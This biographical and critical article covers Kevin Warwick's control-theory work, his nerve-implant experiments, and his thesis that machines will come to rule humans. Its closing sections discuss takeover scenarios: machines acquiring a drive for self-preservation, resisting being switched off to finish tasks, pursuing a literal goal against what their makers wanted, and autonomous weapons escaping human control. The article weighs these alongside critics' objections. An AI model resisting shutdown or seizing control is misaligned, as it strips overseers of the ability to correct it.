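# Kevin Warwick: Career, Experiments and Public Role

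## From telephone apprentice to professor of cybernetics

Kevin Warwick, born in Coventry on 9 February 1954, is a British engineer who has worked on automatic control, robotics, artificial intelligence and links between computers and the human nervous system. He is best known for having doctors implant electronic devices in his arm in 1998 and 2002, and for arguing that machines will come to rule humans. Before that, he spent six years in the telephone service and then made his academic reputation in control theory.

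His professorship was in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to set the next one. A thermostat uses feedback to control a boiler, and a person reaching for a cup uses it to guide the hand by sight. Warwick defined the subject more loosely in an oral-history interview, Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), as the interaction of humans and machines, a matter of "looking at the whole system, how it all works together". He added cheerfully that this lets a cyberneticist research practically anything.

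The interview is the fullest account of Warwick's career. It relies on his memory of events decades earlier, but it mostly agrees with documents from the time. It also gives months and reasons for his moves, whereas the short biographies only list the universities.

### The telephone exchange and Aston

Warwick left school at 16 and in 1970 began an apprenticeship in telephone exchanges with the General Post Office (GPO). The University of Portsmouth's short biography says he joined British Telecom, but the GPO's telephone business took that name only later. He served three years as an apprentice and three as a technician, tracing faults inside the exchange and sometimes outside it, and studied for vocational exams at Coventry Technical College. He also played with the equipment, and once he and his colleagues patched ten separate calls together to see what would happen. One pair kept talking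 while everybody else listened, and when the technicians restored the lines, the other nine pairs started gossiping about what they had heard.

By his early twenties Warwick had decided he would never rise far without a degree. He needed A levels first, so he taught himself physics in his coffee breaks from an 800-page library textbook, went to a Birmingham school for the practical work, and got a C.

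Warwick started his degree at Aston University in 1976 and, if the course took three years, graduated in about 1979, which leaves just enough time for a doctoral thesis dated January 1982. He told the Archives of IT that he worked in the exchanges until 1976 and only then went to Aston. A profile in Times Higher Education, *The latest in silicon implants*, supports this account, since it says he won his place at 22, the age he reached in February 1976. Several biographies instead date the degree itself to 1976, and according to Portsmouth's, he earned it while still at British Telecom. The error may come from wording like that in BBVA OpenMind's *Kevin Warwick*, where he "took his first degree" at 22, which a reader can easily take to mean that he finished it.

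At Aston he studied electrical and electronic engineering. He already knew communications, so he focused on control and measurement, which were new to him. His final-year project used a microprocessor, a technology then too new for the course to cover. He graduated with a first and planned to stay for a PhD, but his intended supervisor, Tony Barker, moved to Swansea. Barker told him that Imperial College London was the best place for computer control, and Warwick went there to work under John Westcott. About two years in, his student grant no longer covered his costs, so he took a job at Imperial as a research assistant. The job required him to use the theory to run a real heating system and a real robot.

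### The self-tuning controller

To design a feedback controller, an engineer normally needs a model of the system, such as how much heat a given amount of fuel produces and how long it takes. Often the engineer knows the form of the model but not the values of its parameters, or the values drift as conditions change. At each sampling instant, a self-tuning controller estimates the parameters from the system's inputs and outputs, then computes and applies the feedback that would be right if those estimates were true.

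A system with one unknown number and no noise is enough to show the loop at work:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + 0.5·u(t)

Here y is the measured output, u is the control input, and the true value of a, which the controller does not have, is 0.9. The designer wants the output to halve at every step. With feedback u = −f·y, the next output is (a − 0.5f)·y, so halving requires f = 2(a − 0.5). The factor a − 0.5f is the *pole* of the controlled system. A disturbance dies away if the pole lies between −1 and 1, and grows if it lies outside that range. Choosing the feedback to put the pole at a desired value, here 0.5, is called *pole placement*.

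Suppose y starts at 10 and the first guess is a = 0.7. Then f = 0.4 and u = −4, and the controller's model predicts an output of 5. The real output is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Solving 7 = 10a − 2 gives a = 0.9, so one wrong prediction is enough to find the true parameter. The feedback becomes u = −0.8y, the next input is −5.6, and the output falls to 6.3 − 2.8 = 3.5, half of 7 as wanted. A fixed controller built on the first guess would have kept multiplying the output by 0.7 at each step, so the output would still have shrunk, but more slowly. If the true a had been 1.3, the same controller would have let the output grow by 10% at every step.

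If a random disturbance adds 0.5 to that first reading, the same calculation gives a = 0.95, so a controller that relied on single readings would change its feedback with every disturbance. The usual remedy is *recursive least squares*, which looks for the parameters that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. Each new reading shifts the estimate in proportion to the latest error. A "forgetting factor", typically between 0.95 and 0.99, discounts old readings so that the estimate can follow a system that changes. But when successive disturbances are correlated, least squares settles on biased values, however long it runs.

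Delay can make feedback overshoot. If each input takes an extra step to act, so that y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.5u(t−1), the feedback u = −0.8y, which worked well without the delay, takes the output from 10 to 9, 4.1, 0.09 and then −1.56. This happens because the feedback at each step does not account for the previous correction, which has yet to take effect.

### What Warwick added

Self-tuning was an established field when Warwick came to it. Its founding paper, *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, was published in 1973 and reprinted in a collection of seminal papers in control theory (Åström and Wittenmark, 2001). Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark combined a least squares estimator with a *minimum variance* regulator, which chooses the input that minimizes the output's expected squared deviation. To their surprise, they proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the one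 an engineer would have computed from the true parameters, even though the estimates are biased. They also showed that the algorithm could run on a small process computer.

Warwick described the method's weaknesses in his thesis, *Self-Tuning Controllers via the State Space* (1982). It required the exact length of the delay, and it could require excessive inputs because it was based only on the output. It was also liable to become unstable where an input's delayed effect outweighs its first effect, because cancelling the output then takes larger and larger inputs. By 1979 Wellstead and colleagues had avoided most of these problems by using pole placement instead of minimum variance. Warwick did not invent pole placement self-tuning or claim that he had.

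His addition was the state space. Earlier self-tuners described a system by weighted sums of its past inputs and outputs, which engineers write as polynomials. A state-space description uses a list of internal quantities that, together with the inputs, fix what the system does next. In the delayed example above the output alone is no longer enough, because the previous input is still in transit. The pair y(t) and u(t−1) is enough, and that pair is the state. Feedback can then draw on both, and placing the poles at 0.5 and 0 gives

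u(t) = −0.72·y(t) − 0.4·u(t−1)

From 10 the output now goes to 9, since no input can act sooner, and then to 4.5 and 2.25.

In *Self-tuning regulators*, Warwick (1981) showed that for pole placement of this kind the feedback has a simple expression in terms of the estimated parameters. The thesis turned this result into a working loop. The controller estimates the parameters by recursive least squares and reconstructs the state from past inputs and outputs, since in most real systems no sensor can measure it directly. It then solves a set of linear equations for the feedback, applies the input and repeats the cycle. The designer has to specify only the longest possible delay, because the model includes coefficients for the whole range of possible delays, and those that correspond to no real effect are estimated at about zero.

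Warwick compared the controller with the polynomial version of pole placement in a 5,000-step simulation. The simulated system was the awkward kind, with a delayed effect larger than the first one. Halfway through, he lengthened its delay from one step to two. Variance in the results is the average squared deviation, so a lower variance means a steadier signal.

| Controller | Output variance, delay 1 | Output variance, delay 2 | Input variance, delay 1 | Input variance, delay 2 |
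|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| State space | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The results were mixed. The older controller held the output steadier than the state-space controller before the delay changed, and slightly less steady afterwards. The change barely affected the state-space controller, which also used far gentler inputs throughout. This matters for real valves and motors because they can only move so far. However, the comparison covered only one simulated system. Warwick also argued that his method needs fewer calculations, which mattered on the microprocessors of 1982.

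The theoretical result concerns the *self-tuning property*, which means that the control input calculated from estimated parameters can converge to the input that the true parameters would give. Warwick (1982), in *Self-tuning property of state-space self tuners*, derived a general rule for pole placement controllers that includes earlier schemes as special cases. In the thesis version, Warwick assumed that the estimates had settled, in which case least squares leaves prediction errors uncorrelated with the past inputs and outputs in the model. He showed from this that the prediction errors must equal the real random disturbance, so the controlled system behaves as it would if its parameters had been known from the start.

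In the state-space case, related disturbances keep the parameter estimates biased, so neither the feedback computed from them nor the reconstructed state approaches its ideal value. Yet the product of that feedback and state, which is the input the controller applies, can converge to the correct one. The proof assumes that the estimates converge, as Åström and Wittenmark had also done, and does not show that they will.

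Two years later, in *Filtering techniques in self-tuning*, he and his supervisor used the state space to compare the state estimates that other researchers' controllers effectively use, including controllers whose designers had never mentioned a state (Warwick and Westcott, 1984). They found that the estimate is optimal only if it leaves out the newest output reading, which many popular self-tuners include. Such an estimate minimises the error in reconstructing the state, but it does not guarantee the steadiest output. In the thesis simulation, the polynomial controller, which uses the newest reading, had the lower output variance until the delay changed. Without noise, the two kinds of estimate no longer differ, and the thesis shows that the two pole placement controllers are then identical.

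This was a useful reworking of a field that others had founded. It connected self-tuning with the state-space methods that already dominated much of control engineering, and gave Warwick a specialism before he was 30.

### Newcastle, Oxford, Warwick, Reading

Warwick next became a lecturer at Newcastle University, before going to Oxford. He dated the Newcastle post to between November 1982 and the summer of 1985, and the University of Reading's *Vice-Chancellor thanks Professor Kevin Warwick for his service* (2013), issued when he left Reading, gives the same order. The short biographies from Portsmouth and OpenMind put Oxford before Newcastle.

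At Newcastle he and a colleague, Costas Goutis, won a large European grant for a robot that could look into a pot of mixed parts, identify the bolt or screw it needed, and pick it up properly. The project led him into artificial intelligence. He moved to Oxford because the job offered more research. He wrote a book on control systems there, and through his college, Somerville, he talked over dinner with people who worked on Parkinson's disease and on technology for paralysed patients. These conversations led to nothing at the time, but he traces his medical contacts, and so in part the later implants, to them.

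He then spent one year at the University of Warwick, and had been there only about three months when he got the job at Reading. IT History Society's *Kevin Warwick* dates the offer of the chair to 1987, which is consistent with his taking it up in the summer of 1988, when he was 34. Some profiles give his age as 32 or 33, which is too low for his arrival, though 33 would be right for the offer.

The University of Reading made Warwick both Professor of Cybernetics and head of the department. The department was in poor shape, with about seven academics and too few students. He set out to make the course more interesting, bring in research money and build links with industry, and he moved the research towards robots that made their own decisions.

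By the age of 40 he also held two higher doctorates, both Doctor of Science (DSc) degrees, from Imperial College and the Czech Academy of Sciences. An earned higher doctorate ranks above a PhD. Candidates submit a body of published research, and examiners judge whether it makes a substantial contribution to its subject. Universities also confer the DSc as an honour, so the University of Reading listed his two earned DScs separately from his six honorary doctorates.

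He stayed at Reading for 25 years. On 20 December 2013, Coventry University (2013) announced that he would become its Deputy Vice-Chancellor for Research, the senior manager in charge of research across the university, on 1 April 2014. Biographies tend to omit when he left, but Coventry University (2016) announced his successor on 1 March 2016 and said he would retire at the end of that month, after two years in the post. The university thanked him for, among other things, managing its performance in the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the government's assessment of university research. His part in that must have been limited, because Coventry had already made its submission when it appointed him. He has since been emeritus professor at both Reading and Coventry, though the interviewer who recorded his oral history in June 2019 still introduced him as Coventry's Deputy Vice-Chancellor.

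## Experiments linking nerves and machines

On 24 August 1998, a doctor named George Boulos implanted a glass capsule in Warwick's upper left arm. The capsule held a chip that identified Warwick to the computers in his department at Reading. In 2002, surgeons put electrodes into a nerve in the same arm, which carried signals in both directions between the nerve and a computer. The two experiments are known as Project Cyborg.

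### The 1998 chip

The capsule, 22 mm long and 4 mm across, contained a radio-frequency identification (RFID) device, a microchip with a small antenna and no battery. When the antenna passed close to a larger coil carrying an electric current, it picked up enough energy for the chip to transmit a number by radio. In *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, Warwick explained that the team chose the upper arm because nobody was sure how well the chip would work, and he could move his arm around until the signal got stronger. Sterilising the device was harder than implanting it. According to Times Higher Education, a chip exploded in boiling water and acid did not work, so Warwick heated the implant in an oven and took antibiotics.

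Warwick kept the chip in for nine days. In *Cyborg 1.0*, an article for Wired magazine, he recalled that antennas around the department passed the chip's signal to a computer, which said "Hello" at the main entrance, opened his laboratory door as he approached and switched on the lights.

The computer only recognised the capsule's number and carried out the actions that a programmer had assigned to its owner. The capsule had no electrodes and touched no nerve, so it could neither detect what Warwick felt or intended nor make him feel anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have had the same effects. An implant is harder to lose or steal than a card, and nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam later offered similar chips to their customers. But a chip of this kind transmits only when a coil is near, so it could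 not have served as the tracking implant he proposed for a child in 2002.

### Into the median nerve

The median nerve runs down the arm into the hand. Some of its fibres carry commands to muscles, and others carry sensations back from the thumb and nearby fingers, both as brief electrical pulses. A single electrode implanted close to a fibre can record these pulses and can also trigger new ones by passing a current.

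Warwick had several reasons for wanting an implant. He told the Archives of IT that an operation on his father's brain, which cured a severe phobia, had shown him how much a small physical change could do. He also saw enhancement as a way for humans to keep up with machines that he expected to rule them. His partners at the National Spinal Injuries Centre at Stoke Mandeville Hospital wanted to restore some movement to limbs that injury had cut off from the brain.

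The implant was a microelectrode array, a silicon plate 4 mm square with ten rows of ten needles. Each needle was 1.5 mm long and had a platinum-coated tip. The University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002) records that the neurosurgeon Peter Teddy led the operation at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford on 14 March 2002, with Amjad Shad assisting and Brian Andrews in attendance. The surgeons opened the arm at the wrist and used a pneumatic tool to drive the needles into a bundle of nerve fibres. They then ran the wires under the skin to a second cut 16 cm up the arm, where they came out and joined a terminal pad.

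The operation took two hours. Collins reports in *Couples' nervous system linked by implants in limbs* that the surgeons had practised on sheep. Warwick knew he was risking permanent damage to his left hand. He wrote in Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002) that the project cost well over £500,000, and he credited three technology companies with making it possible.

Andrews co-led the research team, which included Ali Jamous and Brian Gardner from Stoke Mandeville. Mark Gasson was the lead researcher at Reading. He, Hutt, Goodhew and Kyberd wrote the main papers with Warwick and the surgeons. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002), a report for Discover magazine, described almost all of the team's equipment as off-the-shelf technology.

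Selim and Drinkell also counted 22 wires coming from the array, which would mean that only about a fifth of its electrodes were connected. The circuitry amplified, filtered and digitised the signals for a computer. The recordings were usable, although some critics had predicted before the operation that they would be a useless average of many fibres. The team did not extract much from them, however. In *On the viability of implantable electrodes for the natural control* (2012), Ortiz-Catalan, Brånemark and colleagues noted that the recordings served only for threshold detection, in which the computer registered whether activity had passed a set level and did not try to work out which finger was moving, or how far.

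The array's position also limited what it could record. Most of the muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, and their nerve branches leave the median nerve well above the wrist. Electrodes at the wrist can pick up signals to some small hand muscles and sensory signals produced by movement, but they miss most of the signals that close a fist.

In the other direction, the computer sent pulses of current into the nerve. Warwick took about six weeks to learn to notice them and tell them apart, according to Warwick (2007).

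### The robot hand and the wheelchair

The main test used a robot hand with force and slip sensors. Warwick, blindfolded, moved his own hand, and the computer used the signals from his nerve to control the robot hand. As the robot hand gripped an object, the sensor readings set the rate of the pulses sent back into his nerve, completing a cybernetic feedback loop. A tighter grip produced more pulses, and he had to judge from these alone when to stop squeezing. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* that he learned to apply an appropriate force to an object he could not see.

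The robot hand may have made the task easier. Mackenzie's *The Application of Implant Technology for Cybernetic Systems*, a student summary, mentions 12 days of practice and microprocessors in the hand that kept its grip just firm enough to hold the object. If these microprocessors were active during the test, a good grip was partly due to them.

Warwick then repeated the test from Columbia University in New York, with the robot hand still in Reading. His nerve signals travelled to the hand over the internet, and the fingertip readings came back the same way. "My body was effectively extended over the Internet," he told Scientific American. A 2002 review of his book *I, Cyborg* on jmason.ie complained that he could have worked a robot arm on the other side of the office, and that New York was just a better photo opportunity. The complaint is a little unfair, since distance adds delay, which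 makes any feedback loop harder to control. But the array did the same job in both places, so the New York test revealed little more about the link between nerve and machine.

The wheelchair needed even less information. Its controller cycled through the possible actions, and Warwick opened or closed his hand to stop at the one he wanted. Steering this way is slow, but it requires only one reliable yes-or-no signal, which could matter a great deal to a paralysed person who has only one usable signal left.

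### The ultrasonic cap

In another test, the team fixed ultrasonic sensors to the rim of a baseball cap and used their output to stimulate the nerve. Warwick felt no pulses when nothing was in range. As an object came nearer, the pulse rate rose linearly until the object was 30 cm away, then stayed at its maximum.

Once he could recognise the pulses, he learned what they meant in five or six minutes. In front of witnesses, he walked blindfolded through a cluttered laboratory, more slowly than normal but without bumping into things. When a researcher moved a board towards or away from him, he tried to keep a constant distance from it. An object that approached quickly frightened him, which he took as a sign that his brain had linked the pulses directly to nearby objects. He said the pulses felt like neither touch nor movement.

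The test showed that a person can use artificial nerve pulses to judge distance, but not that an ultrasonic sense requires surgery on a nerve. In *The Diminishing Human-Machine Interface* (2013), Warwick described later experiments in which a coil vibrated a small magnet under the skin of a fingertip. The vibrations carried the same kind of distance information, and again people understood it within minutes. If the aim is only to give someone an ultrasonic sense, a magnet can do so with a much smaller operation.

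### From one nervous system to another

The last link was with his wife, Irena. She had fine needle electrodes inserted through the skin into a nerve in her arm instead of an array. Physiologists had used this technique, called *microneurography*, on volunteers since the 1960s. Her wires stayed in for a day at most. When she moved a finger, a computer picked up the activity in her nerve and sent a signal over the internet to a second computer, which passed it by radio to the circuitry on Warwick's arm. He felt a tingle like a mild electric shock. The link also worked in the other direction, and Irena said the signal felt like a bolt of lightning running down her palm into her finger. Each could tell when the other had moved, even though both were blindfolded.

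When Warwick's wife, Irena, moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses, which is enough to send Morse code. The published claim was similarly modest. In *Thought communication and control*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) reported signalling between two nervous systems and called it a first step towards thought communication, which would require implants in the central nervous system. Guinness World Records uses equally careful wording in its record title, *First electronic communication between human nervous systems*.

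Warwick himself described the experiment less carefully. *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (Tucker) quotes him in 2006 calling it the first "purely electronic communication from brain to brain". Giulio Ruffini, who later helped send coded words from someone in India wearing a cap that recorded brain activity to people in France with magnetic stimulators on their heads, objected that Warwick's link ran through the nerves of the arm. Ruffini was right. Irena's movements began in her brain and the tingling ended in Warwick's, but the same is true when one person taps another on the shoulder. Warwick (2007) returned to describing a "telegraphic" link between nervous systems, with communication between brains as the eventual aim.

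Warwick's rivals could also use the term "brain to brain" loosely. In the University of Southampton's *Communicating person to person through the power of thought alone* (2009), Christopher James credited Warwick with a link through the nervous system but described his own experiment as the first "true brain to brain interfacing". In James's experiment, however, the signal reached the second person through the eyes, as a flashing light, and a computer had to read the message from that person's brain activity.

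Before the operation, Warwick hoped to record signals associated with emotions. The closest he came was a piece of jewellery, worn by Irena, that turned from blue to red when activity in his nerve suggested excitement. The neuroscientist John Chapin told Selim and Drinkell that sending thoughts was "effectively impossible", because abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout the brain. Warwick replied that stimulating particular areas can already produce fear or anger, and that the brain adapts well to new input. His experiment cannot settle the argument, because he and Irena exchanged only signals that a hand had moved.

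### Safety and the strength of the evidence

Surgeons removed the array on 18 June 2002, after 96 days, because of mechanical fatigue in the connection through the skin. Warwick had no infection and noticed no loss of feeling or movement in his hand, and later tests found no measurable lasting damage. *Invasive neural prosthesis for neural signal detection and nerve stimulation* (Gasson, Hutt and colleagues, 2005) reports that electron microscope images of the array showed no sign of significant rejection by his body.

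These findings are useful, but a test on one healthy volunteer cannot show how often such an implant goes wrong. *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans* (Wendelken, Page and colleagues, 2017) reports that one of two amputees who had similar arrays put into their arm nerves developed an infection, from which he recovered fully.

Another weakness of the tests of control and sensation is that the only long-term subject was also the lead investigator. He knew what each experiment was meant to show, had staked his reputation on it, and was the only person who could describe what the pulses felt like. A stronger test would have included some runs in which the pulses were unrelated to the robot's grip, without telling him which, and compared his performance on the two kinds of run. The team's inference that he learned to use the pulses is plausible, since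 his response to stimulation improved considerably during the trial, but the size of the effect in other people is unknown.

*I, Cyborg* is the fullest first-hand account of this work. Warwick was writing it three weeks after the operation, and it came out in August 2002, two months after surgeons removed the array. The book is valuable as a record of what he hoped and felt at the time, but the papers are more reliable for results because they came later, his colleagues share responsibility for them, and their claims are narrower.

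Researchers in the field disagreed about Warwick's work. Inman Harvey of Sussex University called him a "buffoon", but was criticising his predictions, which Harvey thought ridiculous. Philip Kennedy, who had already implanted electrodes in the brains of five patients, told Selim and Drinkell that the field was so new that any observation mattered, especially one on a human. Both views are reasonable, because the experiments were much more modest than the predictions.

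### The first cyborg?

Warwick claimed that the chip implanted in him in 1998 made him the world's first cyborg, and the press nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg". Whether the claim is true depends on how "cyborg" is defined.

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg" in 1960, in an article about adapting astronauts' bodies to space. They meant an organism with added parts that work with it as one self-regulating system, without the person having to think about it. One of their examples was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly injected chemicals. Warwick's 1998 chip does not meet this definition because it regulated nothing in his body. The 2002 array comes closer, since it formed a feedback loop with his nerves, but he had to attend to the pulses and act on them. A pacemaker that senses the heartbeat and stimulates the heart when the beat falters fits much better,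 and surgeons had been implanting pacemakers since 1958.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the looser criterion of embedding or melding technology with the human body, especially the brain. Pacemakers meet it, and so do cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve so that deaf people can hear. Both were in use long before 1998.

Warwick's case is strongest under a definition that requires enhancement, meaning that the technology gives a healthy person an ability that humans normally lack. This excludes most medical implants. It also counts against the 1998 chip, since anyone with the right card could have opened the same doors, but the ultrasonic sense of 2002 qualifies. Even then, it is hard to prove that he was first. Gasson and colleagues made the more defensible claim that nobody had used such a device with a healthy human before.

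### Neurons in a dish and tremor in the brain

Warwick later worked on a robot controlled partly by living nerve cells. He and his colleagues grew about 100,000 neurons from the brains of rodent foetuses in a dish with an 8-by-8 grid of electrodes in its base. After about ten days, they looked for a pair of electrodes where stimulating the first produced activity at the second more than 60% of the time, while stimulating any other electrode did so no more than 20% of the time. They then connected the pair to a small wheeled robot. When its sonar detected a wall about 20 cm ahead, the computer stimulated the first electrode, and activity at the second made the robot turn. Warwick called the culture the robot's brain and its sole decision-maker. At the start, though, it was closer to a relay, because the researchers had chosen a pathway that already worked and decided how the robot would respond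 to its activity. He reported that the robot got better at avoiding walls as often-used pathways grew stronger, but learning from reward and punishment was still a subject for research.

His work on Parkinson's disease had a more direct medical use and a personal connection, since his grandfather had lived with the disease for as long as Warwick could remember. Deep brain stimulation controls tremor with electrodes inside the brain. In the devices Warwick described in 2013, the current ran continuously at 150 to 180 pulses a second, and patients needed surgery about every two years to replace the battery. He and colleagues in Oxford and Reading used the same electrodes to record brain activity and trained artificial neural networks to recognise the patterns that come several seconds before a tremor, so that the stimulator could switch on only when needed. Missing a tremor would leave the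 patient shaking, a much worse error than a false alarm, which would only waste some battery power. The networks predicted tremor from the recordings, but in 2013 the team was still comparing methods to find one reliable enough for practical use.

### Implants for patients since

Brain stimulation that responds to the patient's brain signals has since reached ordinary medicine. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Medtronic system that adjusts the current for people with Parkinson's disease as those signals change. The system has the same aim as Warwick's predictor, but it responds to the strength of a brain rhythm and does not forecast tremor.

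Brain implants for paralysed people do much more than the array in Warwick's arm did. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues describe a patient paralysed in all four limbs who could still move a computer cursor 1,000 days after receiving a microelectrode array. By 2025 a man with motor neurone disease, in a trial at the University of California, Davis, could talk through a synthetic voice driven by arrays in the part of his brain that controls speech. Warwick (2013) presented his implant as the first human use of the array later used in the cursor trials, but it was hardly their source. When his array was still in his arm, other researchers had already used implants in monkeys to move cursors and robotic limbs, and John Donoghue's group at Brown University was preparing for human trials.

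For people who have lost an arm, some of the longest-lasting results come from cuffs that wrap around a nerve without piercing it. *A methodological framework for the efficient characterization of peripheral nerve stimulation parameters*, published in 2025, describes two men with such cuffs. In one of them, stimulating the median nerve still produced sensations eight years after he received his implant. Such research dates to at least 1974, when an amputee with a single cuff-like electrode felt limited sensations in the missing hand.

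Wendelken and colleagues at the University of Utah ran the experiment most similar to Warwick's, using the same type of array, which had been invented at Utah. Each of their two amputees had one array in the median nerve and another in the ulnar nerve for four to five weeks. One of them could control five separate movements of a virtual hand and wrist, and the arrays produced up to 131 distinct sensations in the missing hand. The Utah team cited Warwick's implant as a predecessor that had controlled one movement with limited feedback, and thought it unclear whether his approach would work in amputees, whose nerves change after the injury.

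## His argument that machines will come to rule humans

Warwick wanted an implant partly because he expected machines to overtake humans. He had said so publicly well before his first implant. His book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997, and the next day he summarised its argument in a Times Higher Education article, *Come in humans, your time is up*. He warned readers to expect "a life of slavery", with humans on farms and perhaps as pets (Warwick, 1997).

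His takeover argument has four premises:

1. Humans rule the earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it. Many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans, even if they never think as humans do and never become conscious.
3. The more intelligent party rules.
4. Humans will not be able to switch the machines off, because they will depend on them too heavily.

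Warwick revised the book slightly in 1998 as *In the Mind of the Machine*, which has a chapter set in 2050. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a mailing list post, quotes parts of the chapter. In this chapter, machines castrate their human labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers work almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and most are worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send them to an incinerator.

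Andrew's review *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999), in the cybernetics journal Kybernetes, calls Warwick's account of machine rule a "worst-case" scenario. It would be odd as a forecast, because the machines keep humans for jobs such as climbing over rough terrain. Farmers mostly gave up draught horses once they had tractors, and machines clever enough to run the world could presumably build a robot that climbs.

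### Intelligence without a human mind

Warwick thought machines would surpass humans partly because the skull limits the size of a brain, while a machine can keep growing and a network can spread its decisions over a wide area. Computers were already faster than people and better at arithmetic and memory. They could also sense things that humans can't, such as ultrasound and infrared.

Mark Bishop, who had worked under Warwick at Reading, thought computers would never have all the faculties of a human mind, and gave three arguments for this in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. The first is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program correctly answers questions about Chinese stories without understanding them. The second is that if running a program could make a robot conscious, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even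 in a cup of tea. The third comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians grasp some proofs in a way that no computation can reproduce.

The arguments about understanding and consciousness could both be right without weakening Warwick's case much, because he had already conceded that machines might lack these things. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding chess. Nor would his case be much stronger if machines turned out to be conscious. Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that Geoffrey Hinton now says they are. Penrose's argument concerns an ability that would matter, but it looks weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Machines can evidently do a lot of mathematics without whatever insight Penrose had in mind.

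Andrew's doubts were more practical. He thought Warwick underestimated how much more flexible living things were than any machine built by then, and that machines' room to expand did not settle whether they would become more intelligent. His view was reasonable in 1999, but today it is a stronger objection to claims about robots that have to move around in the world than to claims about software.

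### From intelligence to power

A more serious problem is Warwick's step from intelligence to rule. Andrew noticed that for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. In that sense, the more intelligent party rules almost by definition. But then Warwick cannot use machines' memory or arithmetic as evidence that they are becoming more intelligent, because he would have to show that they are getting better at dominating. If intelligence instead means skill at mental tasks, machines have plainly been gaining on humans, but it no longer follows that they will rule. The argument seems to work only if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. Andrew's objection succeeds, so Warwick needs another reason to think that machines skilled at mental tasks would take charge.

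Warwick's article contains a counterexample to his argument. He wrote that if someone were born with 1,000 times the normal human brain power, the rest of us could probably drop them in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. He meant that no rival to humanity would come from among humans, but the example also shows that a far more intelligent being can lose to a crowd that already holds power.

Thomas Donaldson, who reviewed *In the Mind of the Machine* for the magazine Cryonics, made a similar point. In the same mailing-list discussion, Grigg (1999) summarised Donaldson's argument that the brightest people do not often run businesses or governments, and that educated Greek slaves served Roman masters without rebelling. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because the gap in intelligence between a Greek tutor and a Roman senator was tiny compared with the gap Warwick had in mind, which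 was between humans and cattle.

Donaldson also objected that machines would have to want power, and that intelligence does not automatically bring desire. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist at Reading, argued similarly in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015) that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off.

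Critics are right that a machine can be intelligent without having a goal of self-preservation. Warwick replied that the threat would come from machines that acquire this goal, either because people build it in or because the machines evolve it. He thought autonomous weapons were especially likely to have it. Even without this goal, a capable enough machine could resist being turned off, because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off.

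A machine can also go wrong while pursuing the goal its makers gave it. Warwick told the Archives of IT about Roger, a wheeled robot that his students built to run a half marathon. They designed it to stay two metres behind an infrared transmitter that Warwick wore as he ran. During the run Roger detected the sun, a much stronger source of infrared, sped towards it and crashed at the side of the road. Warwick concluded that the robot had been trying to do what the students asked, which was different from what they wanted. In the same interview he imagined a fighting machine that learns to tell friends from enemies and classifies its owners as enemies. Roger's crash is better evidence that machines can be dangerous than the gulags of 2050 are, but it doesn't show that a machine would try to take power.

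V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva discussed the book in the journal Human Physiology in 2000 and were not worried by the prospect of machines rebelling. They saw machines as extensions of human organs and expected people to program them with human goals. They accepted that a few machines might go wrong, as a few humans become maniacs, but thought people could then use other machines against the faulty ones.

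Giving machines human goals is harder than this suggests, as Roger's builders found out. An article in Scientific American describes designing AI whose goals never conflict with ours as possible but "far from easy". The point about using other machines is much stronger. Andrew also made it, arguing that the right contest to consider is between a breakaway group of machines and humans who have loyal machines on their side. That makes a takeover less likely and defeats Warwick's claim that superior machine intelligence is enough for one. But the argument depends on the loyal machines staying loyal, and machines that run copies of the same program may all fail in the same way.

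### Networks that nobody can switch off

Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off, and he answered with a military example. In it, a country builds a system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless planes, with no human involved. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has one too. War then becomes a chess game between machines, with humans as the pawns, and neither side can switch its system off without leaving itself exposed. He also thought the internet was already too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to switch it off.

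This shows that switching a machine off can do too much harm to be practical, which is a much weaker claim than that the machine rules. No modern country could do without its electricity grid, but the grid does not rule the country. The military system is more worrying because it also makes the decisions. Donaldson suggested programming computers to consult people about anything outside their assigned task. But in a fast conflict, the side that waits for a human may lose, so both sides have a reason to drop the rule.

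In *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick* (Imanol R.H., 2012), Warwick said that people in London's financial sector sat all day in front of five or six screens, serving the machines that decided and carried out almost all of the city's transactions.

The objections do not refute this part of the takeover argument. Competition can push people to hand over decisions, and dependence can make it hard to take them back. Neither requires a machine to want power or to be more intelligent than a human. Bishop, who rejected Warwick's forecast of machine rule, feared that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a confrontation to catastrophe because they lack human intelligence. Andrew also worried about disasters short of a takeover, such as a hidden fault in a system that everyone had come to trust. These concerns suggest that humans might lose control, which is a weaker claim than Warwick's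 that they would.

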